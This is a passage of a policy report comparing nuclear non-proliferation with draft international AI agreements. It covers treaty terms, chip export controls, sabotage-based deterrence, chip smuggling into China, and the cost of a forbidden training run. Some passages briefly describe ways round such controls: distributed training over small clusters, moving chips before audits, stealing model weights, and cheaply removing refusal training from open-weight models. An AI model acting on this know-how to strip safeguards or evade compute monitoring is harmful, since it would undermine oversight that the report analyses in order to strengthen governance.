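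It is also unclear how much of North Korea's safety comes from the bomb. Nobody invaded the country in the 53 years between the end of the Korean War and its first nuclear test, including the years when it was weakest. Nuclear weapons have not protected other countries from every kind of attack. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's main nuclear site in 1991, and Iran has hit Israeli cities with missiles in the current conflict. An arsenal probably protects well against an invasion to overthrow the government, which is what Kim fears most, but it protects much less against missiles or sabotage.

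Another reply is that Iran got into trouble because it stopped short of a bomb. In June 2025 it was close enough to one to frighten Israel but had no weapon to deter an attack, and inspectors had reported where its main plants were. This is persuasive, but it doesn't show that Iran should have finished the bomb, because moving further away from one could also have made it safer. Between 2016 and 2018 Iran was about a year from having enough material for a bomb, and nobody attacked it. But it lost its sanctions relief, which is why that option no longer appeals to many Iranians.

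Outsiders cannot easily tell what Iran's leaders have concluded. In *Learning from Each Other*, a collection of essays on how the two countries negotiate, Squassoni (2020) found little public evidence that either had learned from the other, partly because Iranian leaders dislike any comparison with North Korea.

The strikes on Iran give Kim a strong reason to keep his nuclear weapons. But for a government starting from nothing, they are at least as much a warning that it could be attacked before it has a bomb as a reason to build one. Iran is somewhere in between. It may still have the uranium, and its enemies do not know where all of it is. But it would have to enrich that uranium further and build a weapon without being discovered by Israel, which has shown that it will attack before the work is finished.

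## What draft AI agreements would do about states that refuse

Proposals for AI agreements differ on how far members should go to stop a state that refuses to take part, and several cite North Korea and Iran by name. One allows air strikes as a last resort, while another only withholds chips. A third lets members withdraw quickly if an outsider starts to catch up, and a fourth has no treaty and relies on threats of sabotage.

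### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. It aims to stop everyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues admit that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign such a deal.

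They think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the deal elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The draft therefore deals at length with countries that don't join.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that would decide only by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions.

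The main limit is on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side could refuse. Smaller runs would need no approval. Members would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model.

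These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 by Belfield's figures, 20 times the proposed ceiling. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025. They set it low because nobody can predict how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and because algorithms improve every year, so the same computation can train a more capable model. To slow that improvement, members would also ban research into more efficient training.

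A separate rule would give members 120 days to move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Running efficiently, 16 unmonitored H100s could reach the lower training limit of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would take about two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24, which makes crossing the upper limit impractical.

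Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, people could keep using existing models. They thought this acceptable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously help much with building superintelligence. That judgement now looks much weaker, because models do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. A new version would probably have to restrict some uses of models as well as their training.

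### From inducements to force

In a companion post, MIRI's technical governance team explains that members would start by offering a state that stays out inducements to join. Members could use the coalition's supervised computing for permitted purposes. Poorer members would get technical help, and the founders would pay for most of the early monitoring.

The NPT made a similar offer of peaceful nuclear technology. North Korea joined to get reactors but still built a bomb. Scher and colleagues worry that a state could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Under their draft, members could normally buy chips from one another, but a sale of chip-making equipment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, which would consider the risk of the buyer withdrawing.

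If inducements failed, members would refuse to sell the outsider AI chips or the machines that make them. They would also need permission to sell it any other advanced chip, which the draft defines as one made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, so much of the outsider's electronics trade could require approval from a body it does not belong to. Its companies could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, unless members decided to stop that too.

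The next step is economic pressure. Members could ban imports of AI services from the outsider, impose trade sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. MIRI's post adds that researchers who move abroad to do forbidden work should know they risk arrest.

The draft allows "protective actions" as a last resort. A member with "credible evidence" that somebody is building superintelligence, or is about to, could hack the project, seize its chips or bomb its hardware. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must spare civilians where practical. The member may not use it to take territory or change a government, and must publicly state its targets and when it will stop.

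Any member could take such action by itself, without a vote. The Executive Council would review the attack only afterwards.

The draft also requires little evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence. It defines unauthorised development that exceeds the limits as such an attempt, so a country that trained its own equivalent of GPT-4 would meet the definition whatever it intended.

### Whom the articles bind

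Under general treaty law, an agreement creates no duties for a state that has not accepted it. The draft's main articles therefore apply differently to members, members that are withdrawing, and non-members.

| Article | Member | Member that has given notice | Outsider, including a former member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limits (IV) | Bound | Bound for another 12 months | Not bound, but members treat a breach as an attempt to build superintelligence |
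| Monitored facilities (V) | Must declare its larger chip clusters | Must give up or disable those clusters and its chip-making equipment | Not bound |
| Chip sales (VI) | Members normally approve them | The same on paper | Members normally refuse them |
| Inspection of suspected sites (X) | Must give access within 24 hours | The same | Has no duty to admit anyone |
| Protective actions (XII) | Possible target, and has promised not to retaliate | The same | Possible target, and has promised nothing |

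The article on protective actions binds only members. They promise not to treat a "measured" attack by another member as aggression and not to retaliate for it. The wording makes no exception for the member under attack, so a state that joined would give up legal protection that an outsider keeps. For an outsider, the article is only a warning. The outsider and any allies that had also stayed out could respond as they would to any other attack.

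Under the draft, members also promise to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against AI development in countries outside the agreement. The NPT bars its members from helping anyone get the bomb but doesn't require them to help stop anyone who tries. The draft encourages members to spy on outsiders but doesn't require it.

The draft's withdrawal article uses the "extraordinary events" test from Article X of the NPT but, unlike Article X, does not require the departing state to give its reasons. The state must give 12 months' notice instead of three, and in that time it must remove its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, members may still attack it if it tries to build superintelligence.

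The rule on chips is meant to fix a weakness exposed when North Korea left the NPT and kept its reactor and spent fuel. But the rule depends on a government cooperating for a year with an agreement it has decided to abandon. North Korea gave one day's notice and had already expelled the inspectors.

Scher and colleagues cite North Korea and concede that it is hard to make barriers to withdrawal work. They mention stronger measures. The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently shuts off the other's clusters, or chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Members could also put key data centres in third countries, where others could seize them. Scher and colleagues left these measures out of their draft because they wanted to keep deterrence to a minimum. Short of force, though, only measures like these would work against a state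 that withdrew and refused to cooperate.

A member that stays in the agreement and cheats must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. Even that may be slow, because at the per-chip speed the authors assume for 16 H100s, a data centre with 100,000 of them could pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. Crossing that limit is a long way from building superintelligence, though, and a run a thousand times larger would take the same data centre about four months.

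The draft also suggests how to deal with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for AI, so that an outsider could comply without signing.

### How well the precedents worked

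Scher and colleagues say that a precedent shows that a measure is feasible, but not that it will be effective. As precedents for protective actions, they cite the UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet malware, the strikes of June 2025 and the campaign to disarm Iraq in the 1990s.

The Iranian examples had mixed results. Sanctions helped get Iran to negotiate but did not stop enrichment. Stuxnet caused only temporary damage. The 2025 strikes disabled the enrichment plants but left inspectors unable to trace the uranium.

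Iraq is the most favourable case, because UN inspectors did oversee the destruction of its weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. But they could do so because Iraq had just lost that war. When Iraq later obstructed them, the United States and Britain bombed it in December 1998. The inspectors left shortly before the attack, and Iraq did not let UN weapons inspectors back in until November 2002. The bombing had again damaged some targets, but inspectors could no longer monitor the rest.

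The draft cites the Security Council's 2006 sanctions on North Korea to show that a state can still face penalties after it leaves a treaty. The legal precedent is sound, but North Korea went on to build dozens of warheads despite the sanctions.

MIRI's post is less cautious and calls North Korea and Iran "good historical examples" of how the world can deal with such countries. Both show how pressure can be applied, but it failed to stop North Korea. The draft agreement compares a single superintelligence built by an outsider to a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard, an AI treaty with the NPT's record would have failed four times, because India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all got the bomb. This is why MIRI wants stronger commitments than the NPT contains.

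### Law, escalation and the two vetoes

The draft's legal case for force rests on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think this also covers an imminent attack, but training a model in a data centre is much further removed from an armed attack. When Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned the raid unanimously. Members also could not make force lawful by agreeing to it among themselves, because the Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty.

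Scher and colleagues reply that states protect their own security whatever the precedents. They concede that an agreement could leave the threat of force unspoken, as similar agreements often do, but argue that stating it openly makes it a better deterrent and lets the drafters set limits. This is a reasonable argument for writing the article, but it does not make an attack legal. The legal problem might matter little to the two leading members, the United States and China, because each can veto any Security Council resolution against it.

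Critics also fear escalation. The authors answer that air strikes would be narrow and come only after diplomacy had failed. They add that members could probably shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby.

Iran's case gives reason to doubt that the draft's limits on attacks would hold. The draft forbids attacks aimed at changing a government, but this was one of the American government's aims in the 2026 war, and a member could ignore the rule. An attack under the draft must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, when somebody verifies that the chips are gone, or when the attacker decides that the threat has abated. In Iran, nobody could verify conditions at the bombed sites afterwards. If verification were impossible again, the attacker alone would decide when to stop.

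The draft also does not distinguish between outsiders with nuclear weapons and those without them. In 1994, South Korea feared North Korean artillery enough to plead against an attack on the North. Attacking a forbidden AI project in Russia, or in North Korea today, would be far more dangerous because both countries have nuclear weapons.

The most serious objection from smaller countries would be that two rivals control everything. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It had a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A simple majority of the council could order an inspection of a suspected site. Under its *Article XII*, the council would also report on each protective action to a conference of all members.

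The November 2025 draft dropped these checks. An inspection would now need consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Presumably either country could also block a finding that it had misused force. The UN Security Council has the same defect, but with five countries holding vetoes.

Scher and colleagues reply that no deal would work without both countries, and that a small council can react quickly and admit more members later. The draft would also give each government the technical body's data and let it gather its own intelligence, so neither would need the other's consent to detect cheating.

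They also admit that governments could abuse the power to centralise chips and track researchers. But they think the present course is worse, since it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. That argument addresses a citizen's fear of tyranny better than a small country's fear of Washington and Beijing. A better reply to the small country is that the United States and China would be under the same training ban as everyone else, whereas the NPT let five countries keep their weapons.

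### Chips only for members

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would use export controls rather than force. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that a new international AI agency had not found compliant with its safety rules. A country that came into compliance could start buying again.

The agreement would not need many members, because the companies that matter are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would grow out of the export controls the United States introduced in October 2022. Members would first give every advanced chip a unique identity and record it in a registry. They would then introduce audits, and later security features in the chips. One feature would make a chip slow down or stop unless it kept receiving signed permission, so members could disable a smuggled batch. Members would withhold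 chips from countries that had not joined the agency only in the last phase.

This design binds only the chip exporters, so an outside country breaks no rule by training any model it can. The design puts pressure on that country because chips go out of date within a few years, and a country that cannot buy new ones falls behind. This would work slowly, and it would not stop a country that already had enough chips for a dangerous model.

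Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies. China, the country best placed to make its own chips, would then be outside it from the start. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, China helps run the agreement.

Belfield draws on two nuclear models. Article III of the NPT allows members to export nuclear material and equipment only under safeguards, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group is a group of exporting countries that formed after India's 1974 nuclear test. These controls probably helped keep the number of new weapons programmes low, but they did not stop A. Q. Khan from supplying North Korea with centrifuges.

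The exporters also made an exception when it suited them. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main rule, although India had never joined the NPT and had tested nuclear weapons. Countries exporting AI chips under an agreement would be similarly tempted to exempt rich customers. Belfield expects that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their purchases.

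Belfield anticipates three objections to the agreement. The first is that it would encourage smuggling and domestic chip production. Belfield replies that existing export controls already do so, that smuggling has been fairly small, and that self-sufficiency is years if not decades away. The second is that the agreement would divide the world unfairly, as the NPT did. The third is that it would antagonise China. Belfield answers that the present controls simply cut China off, while the agreement would offer it a way to regain access.

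Belfield's general answer to critics is that American chip controls have bipartisan support and will continue with or without an agreement. That is a good reply to a country that is already cut off, but a country that can still buy chips freely has less reason to accept it.

### Four months to leave

Finke (2026) assumes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that some states will stay out, and asks how members should prepare. In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China agree to cap training compute, while a few outsiders have much smaller but not negligible capabilities. Members cannot switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

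The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out when members could safely raise the cap. If members could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could also leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

Finke chose four months because an outsider might obtain enough chips for a training run at the agreed cap and start building a data centre for them. Members would need to be free of the cap by the time the data centre was finished, or they might lose their lead. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so the notice period should be no longer than that. Most of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites had longer notice periods.

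The calculation works only if members notice the construction at once. If an outsider starts building on 1 January, and a member finds out on 1 March and gives notice that day, the member is free on 1 July, but the outsider may have finished on 1 May. To keep its lead, the member would need a notice period of two months. The right notice period is the construction time minus the detection time, and nobody knows the detection time in advance.

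Scher and colleagues ask for 12 months' notice of withdrawal to allow time to dismantle the departing member's chips. Finke wants members to be able to leave before a state outside the agreement catches up. A single notice period cannot serve both purposes well. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, so one capable outsider can weaken an agreement among all the other states before it has trained any models.

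The nuclear precedents here are the exit clauses of the NPT and of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defences. Neither clause did much to protect its treaty. North Korea used the NPT clause on its way to a bomb. (Finke gives the clause's notice period as six months, but it is three.) The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because, President George W. Bush said, it hindered defence against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". North Korea and Iran were the usual examples of rogue states at the time. A treaty between the two largest nuclear powers ended partly because of countries that had never been party to it, which is very close to the situation Finke has in mind.

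An easy exit might encourage members to leave as soon as the agreement became inconvenient. Finke defends it by arguing that governments will want a way out, because their view of AI may change quickly, and that a treaty without one makes cheating more likely. But Finke does not discuss how members should respond to a withdrawal they consider illegitimate, the problem the NPT's members have left unresolved since 2003.

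### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states could restrain one another without a treaty. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed. A country that alone had superintelligence might be able to dominate every other country, so governments would try to stop a rival from building it first. They could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, physically attack the data centres. Governments that expect this should be deterred from trying.

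The deterrence scheme has no members, so no state is legally an outsider. A state would become a target because of what it was building. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives the clearest limit, which is that a state should not let AI systems design the next generation of AI entirely by themselves.

They also liken MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme, because MAIM would stop a project before it succeeds. Mutual assured destruction, by contrast, works by retaliation after an attack. They published this comparison in September 2025, five months before the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

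Iran is an awkward model for deterrence. The threat against its nuclear program was not mutual, because Iran had no comparable means of stopping American or Israeli weapons work. The threat also failed to deter Iran, which kept enriching uranium through more than a decade of sabotage until Israel and the United States carried out the threat.

Hendrycks and colleagues also note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. It decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

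Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar system of threatened sabotage and lists more precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on North Korea's programme. Germany was far from building a bomb anyway, and North Korea built one despite the attacks. Barnett and Scher argue that the system could be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it. That leaves little protection for a small country, because the great powers could stop it without facing the same threat in return.

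*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that MAIM could lead to war. If AI projects were well protected against hacking and covert sabotage, governments could threaten them only with missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence itself, and that clear steps of escalation would reduce it. They also advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. This advice would be hard to follow, because many of the same defences also protect against theft.

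The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND call the threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage would be self-defence. Both this argument and the draft treaty's use of Article 51 stretch self-defence well beyond its usual meaning.

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A government would lose its project whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, so a determined government might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that some states might try anyway, but argue that the threat would still help, because such a state would have to spend money on defence and might avoid the riskiest methods. The nuclear record gives their argument limited support. Iraq did switch to a slower technical route after the Osirak strike, but it also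 put far more money and people into getting a bomb.

David Abecassis, who helped write the draft treaty, warns that once AI systems are improving themselves, superintelligence might be only days or weeks away, which would leave rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja think most projections put the interval at months to years. If Abecassis is right, governments would have to strike much earlier and on weaker evidence.

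Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will eventually lead to inspections, since rivals that can sabotage each other have a reason to prefer verified limits. Something like this happened in 1994, when North Korea accepted a freeze with inspections after the United States had considered a strike, though Washington also promised it reactors and oil. But after the strikes on Iran, its government shut inspectors out of the bombed sites.

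## Controlling AI chips compared with controlling uranium

The draft agreements treat AI chips much as the NPT treats uranium, as a scarce physical input that governments can count and withhold. Chips are easier to control than uranium before they are sold, because few places can make them, but harder afterward. They have many lawful uses, the number needed to train a given model keeps falling, and anyone who obtains the trained model can copy it.

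| | Uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | Many countries mine it, and more than a dozen have enriched it | A few factories make nearly all the advanced ones |
| How visible the sites are | Reactors give off heat, but centrifuge halls look like ordinary factories | The largest data centres are obvious from space, but 1,000 chips fit in an ordinary building |
| Lawful and forbidden uses | Inspectors can measure enrichment, and few civilian uses need a high level | The same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model |
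| Copying | Impossible | Impossible for the chip, easy for the model trained on it |
| Amount needed | About 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb, by the IAEA's yardstick, for decades | Falls at least threefold a year for a model of given ability |

### Few factories, many chips

A few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips. They rely on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the machines that print the finest circuits, as Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026). Barnett, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, adds that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. A state that refused to join an agreement could not build such a factory quickly, let alone secretly.

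Uranium exporters never had as much power as AI chip exporters have. North Korea mined its own uranium, and Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all learned to run centrifuges. A few hundred centrifuges can eventually enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

The number of AI chips makes them hard to control. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Governments could count new chips as they leave the factory. Barnett thinks it would be considerably harder to trace the chips that companies have already sold and distributed, and those are the ones a holdout would try to buy.

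### What outsiders and inspectors can see

The biggest data centres are hard to hide. Barnett writes that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large sites. Satellite pictures, power infrastructure and purchase records could help other governments check that a country had not diverted chips elsewhere. A gigawatt site uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, and nearly all of it becomes heat. Finke cites figures showing that the fastest planned construction time for a site of that size is 12 months, so other governments would have time to notice. By comparison, it took about a year and a half to confirm that North Korea's new building at Yongbyon was an enrichment plant.

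Small sites would be harder to detect. With servers and cooling, 1,000 H100s need roughly 1.5 megawatts, which is less than a tenth of the heat that North Korea's small reactor gives off and no more than many hospitals and factories use. Barnett also expects that some governments would hoard chips before a ban took effect and refuse to open military data centres. North Korea kept inspectors away from its waste stores in 1993 by arguing that they were military sites.

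Inspectors would learn less from entering a data center than they do from entering a nuclear plant. Uranium and plutonium carry evidence of their history, which is how the IAEA discovered from a few samples that North Korea's declaration was false. A chip used to train a forbidden model last month looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Robichaud similarly argued in a 2023 Asterisk article that outsiders can locate a cluster of servers but can hardly tell whether its owner is using it for good or ill.

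Engineers are working on ways to tell whether a chip is training a model or running an existing one. Barnett says these methods are still prototypes and demonstrations and would have to withstand attack by a state. Rivals that did not trust the methods could demand to see everything the chips were running. As a last resort, each side could switch its chips off and let the other's inspectors confirm it. This would work, but it would also stop all lawful use of the chips. Limits on highly enriched uranium have very little effect on the civilian economy, because power reactors do not need it.

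A cheat could also use distributed training, in which many small clusters train one model together over the internet. At the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips per undeclared site, using 1,000 chips would take 63 sites. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces, but concedes that a competent adversary might disguise that traffic.

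### Smuggling into China

The best available evidence on how well chip controls work comes from American restrictions on exports to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power.

Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. The first method added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second, used as a check, multiplied the number of Chinese dealers in banned chips by the number of chips each seemed to sell. The two results overlapped, but the combined range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that authorities and journalists detect, which Epoch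 AI put between 10 and 80 per cent.

Other evidence suggests large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

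The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, resembles a nuclear accounting problem. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. In an indictment made public on 8 December, American prosecutors allege that a Chinese executive working on Megaspeed's behalf conspired to divert servers to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). In October, federal agents had arrested a Californian company owner accused of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Courts have yet to test most of these claims.

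Nothing comparable has happened with bomb material. Known black-market cases of weapons-usable uranium since the end of the Cold War have involved grams, or at most a few kilograms.

China's experience probably exaggerates what smugglers could do under an agreement that China had joined. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers there can advertise. If Beijing banned the trade and enforced the ban, the largest market for smuggled chips would shrink, but a smaller market could still supply a small holdout. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about 3 per cent of the world's total, which implies a total of around 22 million. Anyone searching for a hidden cluster of 1,000 would be trying to find about one chip in every 22,000.

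### Chips that report their location

One proposed remedy is to verify where chips are. The toughest version would have each chip answer a signal from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. A smuggler could delay the reply but not speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen could not appear to be in Texas.

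The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing from Nvidia in writing. In July the bill looked likely to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office.

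The Chip Security Act is weaker than the idea behind it. According to the blogger Laiba Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the version that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" audits of the buyer's premises, and gives the department up to a year to impose one. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips out first. The objection is sound, and the same concern is why the IAEA wanted the right to visit at short notice.

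A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet, so Barnett wants chips that stop working unless they keep proving their location, using a mechanism nobody can turn off. That would make a stolen chip useless, which no seal or camera can do to stolen uranium. But it would apply only to the next generation of chips, and the millions already sold would keep working wherever they are.

### The cost of one forbidden training run

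A rough calculation, done for this report and not taken from a published estimate, shows how small a project could exceed the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations.

- An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 3.5 × 10^19 a day.
- A run of 10^24 operations therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days.
- That is five years on 16 chips, or a month on 1,000.
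- Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would have cost about $31 million.

(MIRI's faster estimate, of two years on 16 chips, assumes that the chips use less precise arithmetic and waste less time.)

Thirty-one million dollars is about half of one per cent of the $6.3 billion stolen from Binance in October, and less than one per cent of what escaped the first freeze. Smugglers charge more than the list price, perhaps up to twice as much according to Epoch AI, but North Korea could afford that too. Electricity would add little, since a month at 1.5 megawatts uses about a million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $100,000 at ordinary industrial prices.

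So North Korea could afford to exceed the ceiling, but other obstacles might stop it. It would have to find a seller, and an order for 1,000 chips would be conspicuous even in China's grey market, where one dealer told reporters that companies typically bought 200 or 300 at a time. North Korea would then have to get the chips across the border, supply steady power and cooling, replace the ones that failed, and find people who could run a large training job. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to frontier research.

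Breaking the rule would also leave North Korea far from the frontier, because the treaty sets its ceiling well below that level as a precaution. Barnett estimates that a frontier model requires 10,000 to 100,000 processors. Running 100,000 H100s for 100 days would provide about 350 times as much computation as the treaty allows. The 1,000-chip cluster would need 27 years to do the same amount. The stolen money could still cover the roughly $3.1 billion needed to buy 100,000 chips, but hiding and running them would take an effort on the scale of a national industry.

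### The shrinking amount

These figures apply only to today's algorithms, and better ones keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the low end, a model that takes 29,000 chip-days to train today would take about 1,100 in three years, or a little over two months on 16 chips. At the high end, 16 chips could train it in about a month only one year from now.

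Even at the low figure, falling computing needs would undermine the rule that exempts small clusters. Scher and colleagues point out that if those needs fall threefold each year, the cluster size inspectors must watch falls just as fast. A limit of 16 chips would drop to five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to look for single processors in private homes, which the drafters consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

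Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut computing needs about sevenfold on its own. Treaty members might get no warning of the next such invention.

Enrichment has become more efficient too, but far more slowly. Iran took more than a decade to get from its original IR-1 centrifuges to the IR-6, which does roughly five times the work. AI efficiency triples each year, so it improves fivefold in about 18 months. Better centrifuges also allow a smaller plant, but a bomb still needs about the same amount of uranium.

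Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly revise the ceiling, lowering it whenever a model reaches a given test score with less computation than before. They note that the European Union's AI law already lets officials update such thresholds without a full vote of parliament. These revisions would keep the rule up to date for members, but they would not bind a country that never accepted the ceiling. Each reduction would also require inspectors to find smaller clusters.

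The draft treaty's ban on research into better algorithms might do more. An outsider with few researchers depends on methods that others publish, so the ban would slow it down as well. But some researchers might move to a country outside the agreement, and no government can withdraw a method once it is public. Barnett classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

### Taking a model instead of training one

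A holdout may not need to train a model at all. Companies publish some models as open weights, which means that anyone, including a government, can download the trained parameters for free and run them. Two models already available this way are DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. By the estimates in the draft treaty, each took four or five times more computation to train than the treaty would allow.

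The largest open models are about a terabyte in size, according to Barnett. That fits on a drive the size of a phone, and someone with an ordinary 100-megabit connection could download it in under a day. Although training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of processors, running one copy takes only a few, so the cluster could be well below the size that the treaty's members would monitor.

The owner can also train a downloaded model further. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the draft treaty's cap on such training in three days, and a cluster of 16 would reach it in six months. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but removing those refusals usually takes far less computation than the cap allows.

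Models that companies keep secret are harder to get, but a thief needs only one copy. Barnett explains that normal training creates many, because developers spread the parameters over many chips and save the model repeatedly. If members of a treaty agreed to destroy a dangerous model, none of them could prove that it had deleted every copy, which Barnett calls an unsolved problem. A developer could also secretly keep a copy, much more easily than an outsider could steal one.

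North Korea's hackers have stolen billions of dollars from companies that had strong reasons to protect the money. A frontier AI laboratory may be a harder target, because it can limit how much data leaves its network and a terabyte is hard to move unnoticed. But it would be unwise to rely on this for long against a government that has a corps of hackers and can keep trying for years.

Unlike a trained AI model, uranium cannot be copied. If Iran gave North Korea 100 kilograms of its enriched uranium, Iran would have 100 kilograms less, and inspectors with access could discover the loss. The closest nuclear parallel to a trained model is the set of centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan's network sold, which could be copied without limit. But buyers of those designs still had to build the centrifuges and run them for years, while someone who buys or steals a trained model has the finished product.

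Controlling chips still helps after a model has leaked. A few processors can run only one or a few copies of it, while a data centre can run thousands at once, so a government that wanted to automate its hacking or weapons research would need many chips. A copied model is also only as good as the original was when it was taken. If members of an agreement really had stopped developing more powerful models, outsiders would have nothing better to steal.

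This is a strong argument for acting before a dangerous model exists. The IAEA can start inspecting a country that has already enriched uranium, as it did in Iran, because the material can still be counted. An AI agreement made after a dangerous model has spread would have to control every cluster able to run it.

### What North Korea and Iran can get

North Korea and Iran face stricter chip controls than China does. The United States bans nearly all technology exports to both North Korea and Iran. The UN's 2017 ban on selling machinery to North Korea also covers computers and electronic components.

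There is little public evidence on whether these controls have worked for AI chips. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only China. Neither North Korea nor Iran is known to have trained a model near the frontier, which could mean the controls work or that neither government has seriously tried to train one.

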